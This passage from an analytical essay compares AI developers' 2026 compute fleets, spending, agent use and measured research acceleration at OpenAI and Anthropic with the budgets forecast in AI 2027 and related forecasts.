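Anthropic also decided to postpone pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

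Both can be right, because the arrival of the next model and the arrival of dangerous capabilities are different events. Research continues during the delay, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever researchers have discovered since November. Amodei says in a footnote, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), that smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

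The effect also depends on what Anthropic does with the chips. If it divided its fleet as OpenBrain does in 2026, pre-training would use 16% of its compute, more than experiments and agents combined. Using those chips for experiments for six weeks could speed up research, while using them to serve customers would bring in revenue. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pre-training and would spend the time and compute on post-training as usual. OpenBrain makes much the same switch from pre-training to post-training in early 2027, and its research speeds up.

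Staff changes may slow Anthropic's research more than the training delay does. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. It was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

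Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders would punish a developer for any delay. They could react differently to a large cut in service for paying customers.

None of these measures limits how much compute Anthropic can give to research. CyberScoop reports that Amodei is open to such limits but prefers pausing training until safeguards catch up, because pauses reward companies for making their models safer. Lifland disagrees about which is more promising. Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap on research compute to delay the replacement of human researchers by roughly a year. That is several times the delay from a 60-to-90-day wait.

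## Developers' compute budgets compared with the forecasts

Dean expected the leading company to average 1 million H100e in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. OpenAI ended 2025 with about 1.74 million, but its fleet more than quadrupled during the year, so its average was well below that. The year-end figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was ahead of his forecast.

### The total

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI's data centres will reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by December, which implies that its computing power roughly quadruples again. The table assumes steady growth within each year:

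| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's average fleet (H100e) | 250,000 | 1M | 4M |
| OpenAI's average fleet (H100e) | 210,000 | 900,000 | 3.8M |
| Dean's compute costs | $6B | $16B | $40B |
| OpenAI's compute spending | $6.8B | $16.3B | About $50B |

Dean's forecast fleet sizes are within about 20% of OpenAI's in every year. Some of that agreement is luck, because the 90% interval for the end of 2025 is wide, from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a second method, based on spending instead of electricity, gives nearly the same fleet size for the end of 2025 but a figure a third higher for the end of 2024. Still, total compute is the best-supported part of the forecast.

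Dean underestimated the price of compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That comes to about $13,000 for each H100e, compared with $10,000 in Dean's projection. Epoch AI reports that hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic drove the increase. More expensive chips make a developer more dependent on the customers and investors who usually pay for them.

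OpenAI may not have had the most compute at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million H100e, with an interval from 1 to 2.5 million. Anthropic had 1.19 million, nearly six times Epoch AI's estimate of 209,000 for the end of 2024. Dean had put Anthropic at 360,000 for that earlier date, well above Epoch AI's estimate.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2024

The best evidence on how a developer divides its compute comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. Epoch AI used press reports of them to estimate that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $2 billion on research and $1.8 billion on serving customers that year. Here are those amounts beside the closest groups of rows in Dean's table:

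| OpenAI's accounts | Share | Dean's rows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 44% | Training runs | 40% |
| Research | 29% | Synthetic data, experiments and agents | 25% |
| Serving | 26% | Serving and monitoring | 35% |

Dean's reconstruction looks good at this level of detail, but his figure of 4% for experiments is much more doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million, or 7% of all its compute. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. If Dean is right about synthetic data, experiments and agents, roughly another 41% of OpenAI's compute, worth $2.8 billion, went to something else.

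Unreleased models and failed runs could account for some of that. But developers also do test runs to prepare for a large training run, and those are experiments by Dean's definition, even if OpenAI classifies them differently in its accounts. The true share for experiments in 2024 could easily have been 20% or 30%.

The largest shift in the *AI 2027* compute budget is the rise in experiments from 4% of the fleet to 35%. If OpenAI already gave experiments 30% in 2024, it had made most of that shift before the scenario began. Experiment compute would then grow 70-fold by the end of 2027 instead of 525-fold, and nearly all of that growth would come from the larger fleet.

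The accounts also have weaknesses, since they include projections for the last quarter of 2024 and the research figure depends on a guess. Reporters learned that OpenAI had booked $1 billion for research compute, spreading the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure. Serving's share would be 23% if OpenAI spread the cost over three years and 31% if the $1 billion was the whole cost, both below Dean's 33%.

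Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that OpenAI doesn't pay for. Epoch AI estimates that these chips could add up to 25% to OpenAI's fleet. If they added the full 25%, serving's share in 2024 would rise from 26% to about 41%. It makes sense to exclude them when estimating how much compute OpenAI could move into research, because OpenAI probably can't reassign them. Anthropic does pay for the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models, and they made up about a tenth of its compute in 2025. It may therefore have less compute to move into research than its spending on serving implies.

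### Serving's share rose in 2025

Dean expected the share of compute that serves customers to fall from 33% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that at OpenAI it instead rose to about half. An earlier Epoch AI analysis gives a projection of about $9 billion in research and development spending for 2025, which would leave 45% of the $16.3 billion total for customers.

OpenAI had nearly as much compute as Dean expected, but it used much more of it to serve customers than he forecast. Serving customers took 400,000 to 450,000 H100e on average, compared with 300,000 in his table. Training, synthetic data, experiments and agents together took 450,000 to 500,000, compared with 680,000 in the table.

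This is consistent with Dean's forecast for 2027, because he expected the main decline to start only after 2025. But a company like OpenAI would start the shift with many more customers. Fleet growth would make it fairly easy to cut the share of compute serving customers from nearly half to Dean's 20% by early 2027, because the absolute amount could still rise. OpenAI had roughly 800,000 H100e serving customers at the end of 2025, and 20% of Dean's fleet for early 2027 is 1.4 million.

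Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, mostly on research and training, while its revenue was $4.5 billion. According to Epoch AI, its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and approached $45 billion by May. These figures are well above those in the two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's forecasts. Serving the growing demand must have moved chips from research and training to customers, unless Anthropic acquired new ones just as fast.

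Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what it spent on all its compute in 2025. Anthropic could have protected its research for less money by turning customers away, but it evidently preferred to pay. It isn't clear from the deal whether the new chips went to research or to customers.

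xAI's side of the deal is more telling. It had about 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and it agreed to rent roughly half that amount to a competitor. That is a developer choosing revenue over its own research, the reverse of what OpenBrain does. xAI was also expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e, so it may still end up with more research compute than before. And a company that is behind has less to gain from hoarding chips than one that expects to win. OpenAI's closure of Sora is the best-known case in the other direction, and even there some of the compute probably went to other paying customers.

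### How much compute OpenAI's agents use

No developer publishes the share of its chips that runs research agents, but OpenAI has published enough for a rough estimate. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Suppose the company has 2,000 researchers and each uses that amount every day of the year:

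$2,400 × 2,000 × 365 = $1.75 billion

This is 3.5% of a $50 billion compute budget, very close to Dean's 4% for 2026. Unfortunately, nearly every number in the calculation could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Cost for the year | Share of $50B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.75B | 3.5% |
| 1,000 researchers | $0.9B | 1.8% |
| 3,000 researchers | $2.6B | 5.3% |
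| 250 working days | $1.2B | 2.4% |
| Chips cost half the list price | $0.9B | 1.8% |
| Average use is 1.6 times the median | $2.7B | 5.5% |
| Average use is 6.3 times the median | $11B | 22% |
| Use grew during the year, then stayed at $2,400 | $0.6B | 1.1% |
| Use grew and keeps doubling monthly to December | $1.2B | 2.4% |

Headcount is uncertain partly because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. List prices are higher than the cost because they include profit. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was about twice its serving costs, which is the reason for trying half the list price.

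Heavy users have the largest effect on average compute use. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 a day, nearly ten times the median. OpenAI's September report shows more of the distribution. In August the median was $600 and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Even if the bottom half used nothing and everyone else used the least these figures allow, the average would be $940, or 1.6 times the median. If use follows a lognormal distribution, in which a few people use far more than the rest, the average would be about $3,800, or 6.3 times the median.

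The higher figure, $3,800, is probably too high. OpenAI's agents worked about 25 hours for each human workday in August, so that average would mean about $150 for every hour an agent ran. An average of $940 would mean $38 an hour, which is much closer to the roughly $22 an hour that Anthropic's automated researchers cost.

Growth during the year has the opposite effect. In late March, the median researcher used only $14 a day, according to Tunguz (2026). The three published medians closely fit the recent pace that Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The autumn rate is therefore a poor guide to the rest of 2026. The two growth rows in the table connect $14, $600 and $2,400 with smooth curves and place the $2,400 figure in mid-October.

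If the average is 1.6 to 3 times the median and chips cost half the list price, the autumn rate is about 3% to 5% of the year's budget, and the average for all of 2026 is about 1% to 4%. Dean's 4% is at the top of that range. The estimate supports his view that agents would still use a small part of the fleet in 2026, but it is too imprecise to show whether the share is 4% or 2%.

His path to that figure looks wrong, though, because the actual increase came late and was extremely steep. Dean puts agents at 3% of the budget in 2025 and 4% in 2026. At $14 a day, the starting calculation gives 0.02%. Even if heavy users made the average ten times the median, agents would have taken only 0.2% of the budget in March. These figures leave out researchers' use of chatbots, but that probably wasn't enough to make up the difference.

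Spending on agents can't keep doubling every month for long. Starting from 4% of the budget, it would pass Dean's 6% ceiling within weeks and reach half the budget in about four months. OpenAI will soon have to limit its researchers' use of agents or take chips from other uses, and its choice will be the first real test of that ceiling.

### What the agents can do

The superhuman coder milestone in *AI 2027* requires thirty very fast agents per researcher. In August 2026, OpenAI had about one agent per researcher running around the clock. With 2,000 researchers, that is roughly 2,000 agents. Dean expects 300,000 copies in early 2027. Six more monthly doublings would bring OpenAI's total to about 130,000, so his number isn't absurd, but it depends on the recent growth continuing into February.

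The agents are also far from superhuman at research. OpenAI reports that in October they completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. This weakness is a problem for the forecasts because better serving code is one way to run more agents on the same chips.

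People still supply much of the judgement. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a lot. The agents seem to be most useful for getting code and infrastructure to work, which fits the first stage in the forecasts, before AI has good research taste.

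Models look more capable in METR's tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

OpenAI's agents complete about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them, so their time horizon on this work is only two to four hours. The comparison with benchmarks is rough, because a classifier judged the outcomes at OpenAI and estimated how long each task would take a person. But a gap of about tenfold suggests that real research tasks are much harder for agents than tests with clear answers. Forecasts that use benchmark horizons to predict when the automated coder will arrive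 need to allow for this gap.

### Whether Anthropic's research sped up because of compute

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's estimate that Anthropic has been making progress about twice as fast as before. METR investigators spent 11 weeks examining the company between August and October 2026. They reviewed internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

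Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive research labour must become for overall AI progress to double in speed. If training compute keeps growing at its usual pace, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. She gives labour and experiments equal weight and therefore squares that figure, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

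Her calculation assumes that experiment compute didn't grow faster than usual. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. He assumes that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast then takes about 5.3 times as much labour if research compute follows its previous trend, but only 2.5 times as much of each if research compute rises in step with labour. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration in the second case, compared with 80% in METR's tentative estimate.

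This is a good objection, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rebut it, because a company can run many more experiments without making its main training runs grow any faster. If Tadepalli is right, the shift of compute into research that *AI 2027* places in early 2027 may already have contributed to Anthropic's speed in 2026. If AI labour instead accounts for nearly all of that speed, this would support forecasts such as Aschenbrenner's, in which better thinking makes up for scarce experiments.

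The evidence that could settle the question isn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

### Numbers that developers don't publish

OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, and it has disclosed more about its agents than was available to Dean. But it reports agent use in hours and in dollars at list prices, and neither converts reliably into chips. The 2024 accounts are still the most detailed breakdown of its compute, but they combine experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, which outsiders can't separate. Dean's estimates of each use's share of compute are therefore still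 guesses, even for 2024.

Google and Meta are even harder to compare with the forecasts. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and serves Gemini to corporate customers. The rest supports DeepMind and Google's other products. Meta divides its chips between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. These companies could take compute for an intelligence explosion from advertising or cloud rentals without reducing service to any chatbot customer. The forecasts assume a single fleet of chips shared between research and users of the company's models, which describes OpenAI and Anthropic much better.
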